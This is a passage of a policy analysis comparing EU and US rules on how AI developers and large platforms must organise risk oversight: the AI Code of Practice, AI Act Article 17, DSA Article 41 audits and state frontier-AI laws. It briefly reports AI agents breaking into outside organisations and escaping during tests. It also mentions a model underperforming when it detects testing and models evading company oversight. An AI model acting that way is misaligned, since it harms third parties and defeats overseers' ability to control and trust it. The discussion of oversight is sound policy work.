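| General counsel | Legal work | Legal work, plus monitoring with the staff who assess risk |
| Head of internal audit | No such post | One new hire, supported by an outside firm |

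The repair is inexpensive partly because the general counsel doesn't need to know anything about AI. The ownership condition requires "suitable" executives, but the monitoring condition does not use that word. A lawyer who signs whatever the evaluation team writes would be an example of symbolic compliance. A chief risk officer with technical experience would cost more but would be better placed to disagree with the head of research.

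The company could keep its arrangement without automatically breaking the Code, because the ban on combining the two jobs is a condition of the presumption, not part of the general duty in Measure 8.1. Without the presumption, the company would have to persuade the AI Office that the arrangement was suitable, which seems difficult because the measure lists monitoring and ownership as separate responsibilities.

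If the same company had 150 employees and finances within the EU limits, it could do much less. The simplified monitoring rule requires one top executive and does not repeat the ban on running research, so the head of research might be able to keep both jobs. The board could provide the assurance itself. An official might reasonably object that the Code's purpose still calls for some separation, but the wording favours the company.

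### What changed after the third draft

Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the Code over nine months. The governance working group, chaired by Marietje Schaake, had to satisfy companies, researchers and campaigners who wanted different things. The drafters received 336 submissions on the second draft alone.

Some of these participants found the governance commitment too prescriptive. The drafters thought some readers had mistaken its key performance indicators, which were meant to help measure compliance, for requirements. In the third draft, published in March 2025, the drafters removed the indicators, stated the goal of the commitment and offered several ways to show compliance. LexisNexis (2025) described the draft as a move from prescriptive rules to results-focused expectations.

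That draft gave companies two ways to qualify for the presumption in what is now Measure 8.1. They could meet four conditions much like the final ones, or they could follow any one of several outside documents, including a risk management standard from the International Organization for Standardization and the Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines Model. The 2020 version of the Three Lines Model lets companies blend the first two lines, so a company whose head of research also led safety might have qualified under the draft. The final text closed this potential loophole by keeping only the four conditions.

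Other changes loosened the text, especially on audit. The draft required an internal audit function that was organisationally independent of the executives and followed industry best practice. The final version requires internal audit "or equivalent" and "appropriate" assurance activities. It also drops the central risk function that would have supported the risk executive, and allows independent councils or boards to provide oversight instead of a board committee. A new opening phrase makes all four conditions apply "as appropriate for the systemic risks".

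The third draft also included a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who reported systemic risks to the authorities. The final Code instead lists non-retaliation as one example of a healthy risk culture. EU whistleblower law still protects the workers it covers, but the drafters had wanted a separate commitment partly because participants worried that the law did not cover providers with fewer than 50 employees.

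### Who signed and who refused

The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but no Chinese developers. xAI signed only the safety chapter, having criticised other parts of the Code, particularly the copyright rules, as overreach. It therefore accepted Commitment 8 but has to show compliance with the Act's copyright and transparency duties in another way.

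Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. He did not single out Commitment 8, but it is among the parts most open to the second complaint, since the Act does not specify any internal structure for these providers. The complaint is weaker against the Code as a whole, because Article 55 is so general that almost any useful guidance has to add to it, and Meta remains free to propose a different structure.

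### Enforcement since August 2026

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the AI Office's new enforcement powers: it can demand information (Article 91), evaluate a model (92), order corrective measures (93) and impose fines (101). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative and the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to be ready. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology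 site TIC's en la Web, puts the number of recipients at more than 30. The Office also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, as the drafting chairs had recommended. This channel could be a good source of information on whether a risk executive has any real influence.

The EU AI Office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their agents' break-ins at outside organisations. The Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked how many incidents had occurred and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and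 safety practices in response.

In early December the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it could open formal investigations before the end of the month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Officials have not publicly accused either company of dividing responsibility badly. But asking how a company changed its risk assessment after an incident naturally raises the question of who carried out the assessment and who checked it.

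The cases may depend first on whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises this question, and lawyers disagree on the answer. Signatories are in a weaker position to argue that the Act does not apply, because in the Code's first recital they recognise that they should manage systemic risk throughout a model's lifecycle, including development before release. But a recital in a voluntary code cannot extend the Act, so a court could still side with the companies.

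### Do "appropriate" and "suitable" leave too much room?

Measure 8.1 allocates responsibilities "as suitable", gives them to "suitable" people and bodies, and requires external assurance "as appropriate". A sceptic could conclude that these qualifiers let each company decide what it has promised.

The drafters took this approach partly because they were writing for companies with unusual and very different structures, some of which have councils or trusts alongside an ordinary board. Companies can also satisfy a precise requirement while missing its purpose, which is why the drafters removed numerical indicators elsewhere in the third draft. If the Code required safety staff to make up 10% of the workforce, for example, a company could reach the figure by changing job titles.

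The Code also gives these words some meaning. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, so cost or convenience alone should not be enough to make a choice appropriate. Another recital calls for interpreting every measure in light of that purpose. Under Measure 10.1, signatories must keep track of their key decisions on risk and be able to give the AI Office evidence that they followed the Code. A developer that decides against external assurance should therefore expect to explain that decision. However, the glossary does not define "suitable", which makes its definition of "appropriate" slightly circular.

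This matters more for some conditions than for others. The monitoring condition uses "must not", and a company that lets its head of research hold both jobs will find it hard to claim the presumption. The external assurance condition is much weaker. A developer could conclude every year that assurance was not yet appropriate, and the Code sets no date or level of risk at which that conclusion becomes wrong. The "suitable independent body" is also a problem. The glossary defines independence only for outsiders, so a chief executive might appoint a council of friendly advisers and call it independent.

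Flexible wording also requires a regulator that can challenge a company's reasons. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. The drafting chairs had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit, along with higher pay and faster hiring to compete for technical experts. Several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell warned in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims.

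The AI Office could remove much of the uncertainty without amending the Code, since signatories have agreed to interpret it in line with the Office's guidance. For example, the Office could specify the level of risk at which it expects an external auditor and who may appoint the members of an independent council. Developers could still decide the rest of the structure, and officials would no longer have to argue about these two points with each company.

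## What management systems must providers of high-risk AI build under the EU AI Act?

The AI Act will require every provider of a high-risk AI system to have a quality management system, a documented set of policies, procedures and responsibilities meant to keep a product within its requirements. This mandate covers a much larger group than the Code of Practice, which is voluntary and concerns a few developers. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants will need a quality management system even if it has 40 employees and has never trained a large model.

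### Who counts as a provider

According to the definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a provider is a company, person or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. The definition applies whether or not customers pay. A company that only uses someone else's system is a deployer and does not need a quality management system.

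But under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk. An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants could therefore take on all the duties in this section.

Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses that make a system high-risk, in areas such as hiring, credit, education and law enforcement. AI can also be high-risk as a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs outside assessment under EU law. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, narrowed this product category. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), AI that only assists users or adds convenience has no safety function, though it may still be a safety component if its failure would endanger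 people. The Omnibus also removed machinery from the Act's main high-risk rules. The Commission must instead write matching requirements, including ones based on Article 17, into the EU's machinery regulation.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for, so even a small statistical model that scores loan applications is covered. The duties for general-purpose models depend on what the model can do, but a frontier model's power alone does not make it high-risk. One company can have both sets of duties. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool based on its own model, it would need a quality management system for the tool and would have to manage systemic risk from the model. The AI Office would normally supervise both, because the Omnibus gives it sole responsibility for most systems built on a model from the provider's own corporate group. National authorities supervise most other high-risk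 systems.

### The thirteen elements

The quality management system must ensure compliance with the Act and be set out in written policies, procedures and instructions. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 17* lists thirteen elements of the system. The table groups them by purpose and gives examples for a company that sells CV-ranking software.

| Purpose | Required elements | Example |
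|---|---|---|
| Following the law | Compliance strategy, including how to manage modifications (a); technical specifications and standards, or other means of compliance where standards fall short (e) | A rule on which updates need a new legal assessment |
| Design and testing | Procedures for design (b), for development and quality control (c), and for tests before, during and after development (d) | A test before each release of whether equally qualified men and women get similar scores |
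| Data | Procedures for collecting, labelling, filtering, storing and otherwise handling data (f) | A record of which employers supplied the past hiring decisions used in training |
| Risk | The Article 9 risk management system (g); monitoring after sale (h); reports of serious incidents (i) | Quarterly figures from customers on which applicants the software ranked low |
| Communication and records | Handling of contacts with authorities, customers and others (j); record-keeping (k) | An archive of test results for every version |
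| Resources and responsibility | Resource management, including security of supply (l); accountability framework (m) | A plan for what to do if the supplier of the underlying model withdraws it |

The list determines which subjects the procedures must cover but specifies little of their content. Under point (d), for instance, a provider must decide how often to test, and the Act sets no minimum. This is management-based regulation in Coglianese and Lazer's sense. Unlike the American state laws, the AI Act combines it with requirements for the product itself, including accuracy, human oversight and the quality of training data. A provider whose procedures met the Act's requirements would still break the law if its product were inaccurate.

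### Responsibility under point (m)

Point (m) requires "an accountability framework setting out the responsibilities of the management and other staff" for everything on the list. In practice, a provider needs a written record of who does each job, who approves the work and who is accountable for the result.

Suppose the CV company finds that its software marks down applicants who have taken parental leave, and that fixing the fault would delay a release for its largest customer. Under a good framework, everyone would already know that the head of product decides how to fix the fault and that only the chief executive may approve a release with the fault unfixed. An official could later find out who made the decision. The reference to "the management" also makes it difficult to assign every responsibility to a junior compliance officer.

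Point (m) of Article 17 only requires a company to allocate responsibility, not to have a board committee, an internal audit function or a risk executive independent of product development. A provider might pass a quick inspection with a list of job titles that nobody consults. The head of product may both build the system and judge its risks, whereas a signatory of the Code that combined these roles would lose the presumption that it had allocated responsibility properly. Article 17 also does not make the named managers personally liable. The provider pays the fine, which is up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for a large company.

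The European standard on quality management adds some detail. According to VDE, a German electrical engineering association, the 2025 draft started with a quality policy and a compliance strategy, which should assign responsibility to top management and define roles throughout the organisation. This makes it harder for a chief executive to claim ignorance, but it does not prevent the same executives from both taking a risk and assessing it.

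### The risk management cycle in Article 9

Point (g) brings in Article 9, which requires the provider to repeat a cycle throughout the system's life. Steptoe's *Obligations for Providers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), a law firm's guide, sets out the first two steps:

1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended.
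2. Estimate and evaluate the risks from intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate any further risks that appear in the data from monitoring after sale.
4. Adopt measures aimed at the risks found.

The provider should remove risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those it cannot remove, and give deployers the information they need. It must test the system against metrics and thresholds it set in advance and judge the remaining risk to be acceptable. The provider's own staff make the most important decision in the cycle, which is how much risk to accept, because the Act does not define an acceptable level.

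The rest of Article 17 requires the procedures and people that the cycle needs. The CV company might identify discrimination as a risk before launch but find no sign of it in testing. Six months later, its monitoring under point (h) reveals the problem with parental leave, and the company has to evaluate the risk again. It changes the software under its modification procedure (point (a)) and repeats its tests (point (d)). It may also have to report a serious incident under point (i), because that term includes breaches of EU duties protecting fundamental rights.

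### Small firms, banks and makers of regulated products

Providers may adapt their quality management system to their size, as long as it is rigorous enough to ensure their products comply. In a company of 40 people, one person can reasonably hold several of the roles.

Article 63 originally offered a simplified route only to microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees. The Omnibus opened it to all small and medium-sized enterprises without partner or linked enterprises (European Commission, *Article 63*). Broadly, a partner is a company that holds at least a quarter of another's capital or votes, with exceptions for some investors. A start-up that has sold 30% of its shares to a large software company would probably not qualify. The route's value will depend on which elements Commission guidelines allow a firm to simplify. Risk management, monitoring and incident reporting still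 apply in full.

Financial institutions that follow the internal governance rules in EU financial law are treated as meeting most of Article 17. The exceptions are points (g), (h) and (i), so a bank that develops its own credit-scoring system must still run the Article 9 cycle, monitor the system and report incidents. It does not have to write a second accountability framework under point (m). This seems sensible, since banking rules generally require more independence between those who take risks and those who check them than point (m) does. But banking rules exist mainly to keep banks sound, and a credit model that treats some applicants unfairly can be profitable. The three exceptions address part of this problem because Article 9 covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, including the rights of loan applicants.

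Companies that already have quality management duties under other EU product laws, such as makers of medical devices, may add the AI elements to their existing system. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where those laws protect people at least as well as the AI Act and how far they can then apply in place of parts of the Act, including Article 17.

### Self-assessment and notified bodies

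Most providers of systems for the listed uses will assess themselves, and no outsider has to review their accountability framework before the product goes on sale. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, this procedure, called internal control, applies to every category in Annex III except biometrics. The provider checks that its quality management system meets Article 17, reviews its technical documentation, and confirms that its design process and monitoring match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, the EU's symbol for products that meet its requirements.

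Providers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may use internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent organisation that national authorities have approved to carry out assessments. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and then monitors the quality management system. Providers can generally choose their notified body, so it has a reason to be lenient, like any auditor that depends on its clients. For systems used by the police or by immigration and asylum authorities, a public authority does the assessment instead. AI in a regulated product goes through the assessment procedure for that product.

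Self-assessment saves money and avoids a wait for scarce assessors, but a national authority may not read the risk assessment for hiring software until after the software has rejected thousands of applicants.

### The European standard and ISO/IEC 42001

A provider that follows a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that authorities must then prove that the product does not comply. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission then cites them in the EU's Official Journal.

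CEN and CENELEC, the responsible standards bodies, released a draft quality management standard for Article 17, *prEN 18286* (2025), for comment in October 2025 and adopted the final version, EN 18286:2026, on 12 July 2026. The Commission's decision citing the standard appeared on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* describes how the draft turned Article 17 into controls that a company can implement and audit, with an annex showing which legal requirements the standard covers.

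Apart from EN 18286, the standards for high-risk AI were still in development in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month. The draft risk management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for comment only in May. So a provider can gain a presumption that it meets Article 17 but not yet Article 9, even though the risk management system is one of the thirteen elements Article 17 requires. CEN-CENELEC's claim in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that the standard "changes everything" is therefore premature. By October the Commission had not yet requested any standard for general-purpose models.

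Many companies already know ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard on AI management systems for developers and users of AI. It also covers policies, roles, risk assessment and continual improvement, but it helps an organisation pursue its own objectives for AI and largely lets it decide which risks matter and which controls it needs. EN 18286 is for providers and is based on the AI Act's requirements for their products. A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 should be able to reuse many of its procedures, but the certificate does not bring a presumption of conformity with the Act.

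Standards bodies are private organisations, so their role also raises a question of accountability. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency about how these bodies develop the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Transparency matters because a committee that defines adequate testing for a hiring tool also influences how much discrimination the law tolerates in practice.

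### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The Omnibus attributes the delay mainly to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. CEN and CENELEC had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and legislators concluded that keeping the original date would raise costs without good reason. The case for delay is strongest for biometric systems, because their providers need a notified body if there is no standard, and cannot lawfully sell a new system if no notified body is ready either. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the extra time, although a duty to tell customers about chatbots still applied from August 2026.

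FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act's August 2026 Compliance Split*, a commentary written during the negotiations, reports that data protection authorities warned of a regulatory backslide and civil society groups warned of weaker fundamental rights. According to its recitals, the Omnibus does not reduce protection. This is broadly true of the high-risk rules that will eventually apply, but companies can sell hiring software without meeting the Act's risk management or monitoring requirements for sixteen months longer. Applicants still have rights under discrimination and data protection law, but they may struggle to use them if they don't know how the software ranked them.

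The case for delaying Article 17 was weaker than the case for delaying the technical requirements. A company can decide who is responsible for training data before anyone has standardised how to measure bias. It can also use the self-assessment questionnaire in the *Quality management system guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor. But a quality management system has to incorporate the risk cycle and the technical specifications, so companies that started early might have had to redo part of the work. The new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if the remaining standards are late again, unless legislators grant another delay.

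### Does a product-safety tool suit AI that changes after sale?

The AI Act borrows conformity assessment and the CE mark from product-safety law. A lift changes little after its assessment, apart from wear, but CV-ranking software may change every month as the provider retrains it, the supplier replaces the underlying model, or customers start using it to choose whom to promote. A critic could fairly say that an assessment done before sale soon goes out of date.

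Articles 9 and 17 partly address this criticism by requiring work that continues after the sale. Assessing the provider's organisation also suits a changing product better than testing a single version, since the same procedures should govern the next version. According to VDE, a provider that substantially modifies a system needs a new conformity assessment unless it planned and documented the change in advance. The CV company could state at the outset that it will retrain the software every month and keep score differences between groups below a set limit. It could then retrain within that limit without a new assessment.

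This exception is less useful for changes that the provider does not control. The supplier of a general-purpose model must keep its documentation for such companies up to date, but the documentation will not show how a new version ranks job applicants. The CV company can repeat its own tests on each version or negotiate a contract that keeps the old one available, though a small customer may lack the bargaining power to do so. Article 9 also works best when a system has a clear intended purpose, so it fits CV-ranking software better than an AI agent that can do most office tasks.

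The transitional rule also gives providers an incentive not to redesign their products. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the new rules apply, it can generally keep selling that type without complying, as long as it does not significantly change the design. This is reasonable for a physical product with a settled design, but a company that launches hiring software in November 2027 would have a reason to postpone a major redesign, even one that made the software fairer. Competition will probably force most companies to update their software anyway, and once they significantly change the design, all the duties apply.

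## What compliance function does the EU require of the largest online platforms?

The EU already has a stricter governance mandate for the largest online platforms and search engines. Article 41 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires them to have a compliance function, meaning staff, independent of operations, who monitor whether the company obeys the Act. The duty applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. The Commission has designated Facebook, TikTok and Google Search, and it added ChatGPT in August 2026.

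According to *DSA Recital 99*, legislators wanted an independent compliance function because these companies run complex systems that pose systemic risks to society. Article 34 of the DSA lists these risks, which include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. Companies must assess the risks at least once a year and, under Article 35, take measures against them. The AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense.

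### The officers, their head and the management body

Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces Article 41, whose first paragraph requires one or more compliance officers who are independent of the company's operational functions. A manager who sells advertising or designs the recommendation feed therefore can't also be a compliance officer. Compliance officers must also have "sufficient authority, stature and resources" and access to the management body.

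The head of the compliance function must be an independent senior manager with distinct responsibility for it. The head reports directly to the management body and may warn it about systemic risks or breaches of the Act. The company cannot remove the head without the management body's prior approval, and it must give the head's name and contact details to the Commission and the national regulator.

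Most of the officers' tasks are standard compliance work. They deal with the authorities, advise staff and managers on the Act, monitor whether the company obeys it and any codes of conduct it has signed, and organise the company's side of the yearly audit. They also have a much broader duty to ensure that the company identifies all the risks in Article 34 and takes reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them.

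The company's management body is accountable for the arrangements that keep the compliance function independent, including the division of responsibilities and the prevention of conflicts of interest. At least once a year, it must approve and review the company's strategies for taking up, managing, monitoring and mitigating systemic risks. It must also spend enough time on risk management, take an active part in decisions about it and provide adequate resources.

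Suppose a video platform plans to pay users rewards for watching, as TikTok did with TikTok Lite Rewards before withdrawing the programme from the EU. The DSA requires a risk assessment before the launch of any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks it lists. If the head of product wanted to launch without one, the head of compliance could warn the management body directly. The management body could still go ahead with the launch, because Article 41 does not give the head of compliance a veto.

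The protection against dismissal also has a gap. Article 41 does not require the supervisory side of the management body to approve a removal, so a chief executive who dominates the management body could probably arrange one. The duties fall on the legal entity that provides the service in the EU. For X, formerly Twitter, this is a subsidiary in Dublin, but people elsewhere in the group make many of the important decisions about the product.

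### Comparison with the rules for AI models

Article 41 goes further than the EU Code of Practice on the position of the person who monitors risk, though not on everything.

| Subject | DSA, Article 41 | EU Code of Practice, Commitment 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Voluntary; the detailed conditions only earn a presumption |
| Independence | Officers are independent of all operational functions | The risk executive does not also run research, product development or similar core business |
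| Resources | Sufficient authority, stature and resources | Appropriate staff, money, information and computing power |
| Access to the top | The head reports directly to the management body and may warn it | No right to address the board |
| Dismissal | Needs the management body's prior approval | No protection |
| Tasks | Six listed tasks, including ensuring that the company identifies and mitigates risks | Supporting and monitoring risk management, including risk assessments |
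| Management body | Approves and reviews risk strategies every year; takes an active part in decisions | A board committee or suitable independent body oversees risk management |
| Internal audit | Not required | An internal audit function or equivalent |

The Code is stronger on internal audit than the rules for the largest platforms, and more specific about resources. The rules for high-risk AI are looser than both, since they require only a written allocation of responsibilities.

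The difference in legal force matters most for companies that don't want to cooperate. Meta refused to sign the Code, but the DSA still requires it to have an independent compliance function for Facebook and Instagram. Fines under the DSA can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the maximum for providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act.

### What the audits have found

Under Article 37, each designated service must commission and pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments", or "negative" on each obligation. If the opinion is not "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures (Prighter's copy of Article 37). The detailed audit rules require companies to give auditors information about their decision-making structures, including the compliance function (Eurlexa).

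Most services fail the audit as a whole, but this is weak evidence about their governance, because a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Google (2025) complained that its services had received negative overall opinions although it complied with 94% of the audited obligations.

The results for Article 41 alone are much better. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 reports from the second round of audits. Its percentages correspond to the following numbers of reports.

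| Paragraph | Subject | Positive opinions out of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| 41.1 | Independent function with authority and resources | 22 |
| 41.2 | Qualifications, and the position of the head | 21 |
| 41.3 | Officers' tasks | 21 |
| 41.4 | Contact details for the authorities | 22 |
| 41.5 | Arrangements that protect independence | 21 |
| 41.6 | Yearly review of risk strategies | 21 |
| 41.7 | Management body's time, involvement and resources | 20 |

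Of the 161 opinions on Article 41, 148 (92%) were positive, compared with 79% across all obligations in the Act. All the negative opinions on the article went to one platform, which KPMG does not name, so no paragraph received more than one. In the first round of audits, which covered 19 services, the paragraph on the head of compliance drew the most criticism, with one negative opinion and three positive opinions with comments. Among other things, auditors found that a formal management body was missing.

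These figures suggest that companies can comply with such a mandate fairly quickly and that an auditor can tell when a structure is missing. They are weaker evidence that the structures have any influence. Deloitte's *Spotlight on the year 1 DSA audit outcomes* found that the two obligations with the best results were the yearly review of risk strategies and the duty to have a point of contact for the authorities. Reviewing a strategy for protecting elections is surely harder than naming a contact, so auditors were probably checking whether the review took place rather than how good it was.

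KPMG also reports that auditors often had to examine the facts directly because companies had no governance controls of their own. Some companies had too little evidence of the compliance function's role, authority and reporting lines. KPMG and Deloitte both sell these audits, so they have some interest in presenting the system as working.

### The compliance function at X

The most informative audit is FTI Consulting's audit of X, which covers the year to August 2024. X had appointed its current compliance officer in March 2024, more than halfway through that period. The officer reported to the chief executive, and a written charter covered the rule on dismissal. FTI gave a positive opinion on paragraph 1 and made no recommendation.

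Yet according to X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), the auditors were not sure that the compliance function had enough authority and stature, because the business had often been slow to respond to its requests. They thought this might be because the rules were new, but concluded in their summary that the function needed more influence over decisions. They also found too little evidence that the management body took an active part in risk management, and gave paragraph 7 a positive opinion with comments.

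FTI's positive opinion on the officers' tasks is even harder to reconcile with the rest of its report. One of those tasks is to ensure that X identifies its systemic risks and takes effective measures against them. FTI gave negative opinions on both X's risk assessment, which it found was not rigorous enough, and its measures, which it found ineffective. Its opinion on the tasks was positive because it was satisfied that X had assigned each of them to the compliance officer. This comes close to symbolic compliance, though a compliance officer five months into the job could hardly have fixed X's recommendation systems.

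X then declined to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk and hired another auditor, BDO. Of the 19 services with two rounds of audits, only X and AliExpress changed auditors (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). BDO follows an industry group's guidance, under which auditors often give no opinion on an obligation that the Commission is investigating. BDO withheld its opinion on ten provisions for this reason in *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025). None of the ten was in Article 41, and BDO gave no negative opinion on any obligation it did assess.

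A company chooses and pays its auditor, and under Article 41 of the DSA its compliance officers organise its side of the audit, including the part about themselves. Zornetta (2026) notes in *Beyond Self-Reporting* that the DSA restricts conflicts of interest and long relationships between auditors and platforms. Changing auditors can be beneficial, and some EU laws require it periodically, but the DSA's restrictions do not stop a company from replacing a critical auditor with a more cautious one.

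### What the Commission has enforced

The Commission has concentrated on other parts of the Act. By KPMG's count in January 2026, it had sent 58 requests for information, mostly about risk assessment, recommendation systems, advertising and the protection of minors. These led to 15 investigations, of which it had concluded three, two with binding commitments and one with a fine. The fine was €120 million, imposed on X in December 2025 for breaching transparency duties.

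A company with a weak compliance function has therefore had little reason to fear a penalty for that alone. The investigations into risk assessment may still affect governance indirectly, since a company that has to explain a poor assessment will also have to explain what its compliance officers did about it. If the Commission opened a case directly under Article 41, auditors who follow the industry guidance would probably stop giving opinions on the provisions concerned. The Commission would then lose an outside view of the company's governance while investigating it.

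### ChatGPT's designation

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. It appears to be the first general-purpose chatbot designated in its own right, although the Act also covers AI features inside other designated services, such as Grok on X, as part of those services. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) counts 28 designated services in total.

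OpenAI will therefore need a head of compliance who is independent of the teams that build and sell ChatGPT, and its management body will have to approve a strategy every year for the systemic risks covered by the DSA. If the provider is a European subsidiary, as it is for X, the legal duty will fall on the subsidiary's directors, who may have little say over how OpenAI trains its models in California. The first audit should be due around the start of 2028, and OpenAI will have three months to publish it.

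People use ChatGPT for much besides search, so it may be unclear how far the duties reach. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the designation to be answered only as the Commission supervises the service. Limiting the duties to search would be awkward in practice. If a teenager asks ChatGPT about extreme diets, the answer may come from a web search, the model's training, or both. A compliance officer can't sensibly assess the risk to children by looking only at the answers that involved a search.

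Other dangers are clearly outside the officer's job. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, began in a test at OpenAI, not in ChatGPT. OpenAI's compliance function could do everything the DSA requires without ever looking at the safety of the company's tests.

### Should AI law copy Article 41?

The argument for copying Article 41 is that the Code leaves the risk executive unprotected. Article 41 makes the head of compliance harder to dismiss and lets them bypass an executive who doesn't want to hear bad news. The additional cost should also be modest for companies such as Google and Meta, which have already built such a function.

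The main worry is that a compliance officer checks whether legal duties were met, not whether a model is dangerous. Suppose a developer's framework requires a test of whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon. A compliance officer can confirm that the team ran the test on time, recorded the result and got the right signature. But the officer would need different expertise to judge whether the test was hard enough, or whether the model detected that it was being tested and underperformed as a result.

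Article 41 requires compliance officers to have the knowledge and ability their tasks demand, and one of those tasks is to ensure effective measures against risk. Taken seriously, this calls for some people who understand the technology. A lawyer who could not judge a test might still help by refusing to approve a release until the evaluators had put their own opinion in writing. But the experience at X suggests that an auditor may accept that a company has fulfilled a duty because it has assigned someone the task.

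Copying all of Article 41 would also blur the Code's division between owning a risk and monitoring it, because compliance officers would have to ensure that the company's measures are effective. It would be better to keep that division and give the Code's risk executive two protections from Article 41: the right to report directly to the board, and a rule that only the board can approve a dismissal. The rule should specify the board in its supervisory function, so that the chief executive does not control the decision. The risk executive would still have the evaluation staff and computing power that the Code calls for, which a legal department would not normally have.

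Such a rule could also produce better evidence than the DSA audits have. FTI had to infer the compliance function's authority at X partly from how slowly the business answered the function's requests. An AI law could require the developer to record each formal warning from the risk executive, along with what the management body decided and why. An auditor or an official at the AI Office could then see how often the managers had changed their plans after a warning.

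## What do California, New York and Illinois require of a developer's organisation?

The three American state laws on frontier AI, in California, New York and Illinois, require large frontier developers to publish a description of how they govern themselves and to keep to it. None requires a developer to appoint anyone like the DSA's head of compliance. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws as being about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Internal governance is a small part of the frameworks. California and Illinois also require a channel for employees' warnings, which is closer to a true governance mandate. From 2028 Illinois will also require an outside audit of developers' internal controls.

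### One clause in three laws

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a frontier AI framework to cover ten subjects, the ninth of which is "instituting internal governance practices". New York and Illinois use the same words for this subject.

The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must cover the use of outside evaluators and the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight. A good description of the release decision would include who makes it, though a developer might write only that "senior leadership" does.

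A developer must write, implement, comply with and publish the framework, and compliance is the hardest of these duties to check. An official can see from the company's website whether a framework exists and covers all ten subjects. But if the framework requires the safety committee to meet before a release only "where appropriate", the attorney general would first have to show that a meeting was appropriate to prove a violation.

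In the report that accompanies each new model, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. If the framework promised a committee meeting, the developer would have to report that meeting, or its omission would be noticeable.

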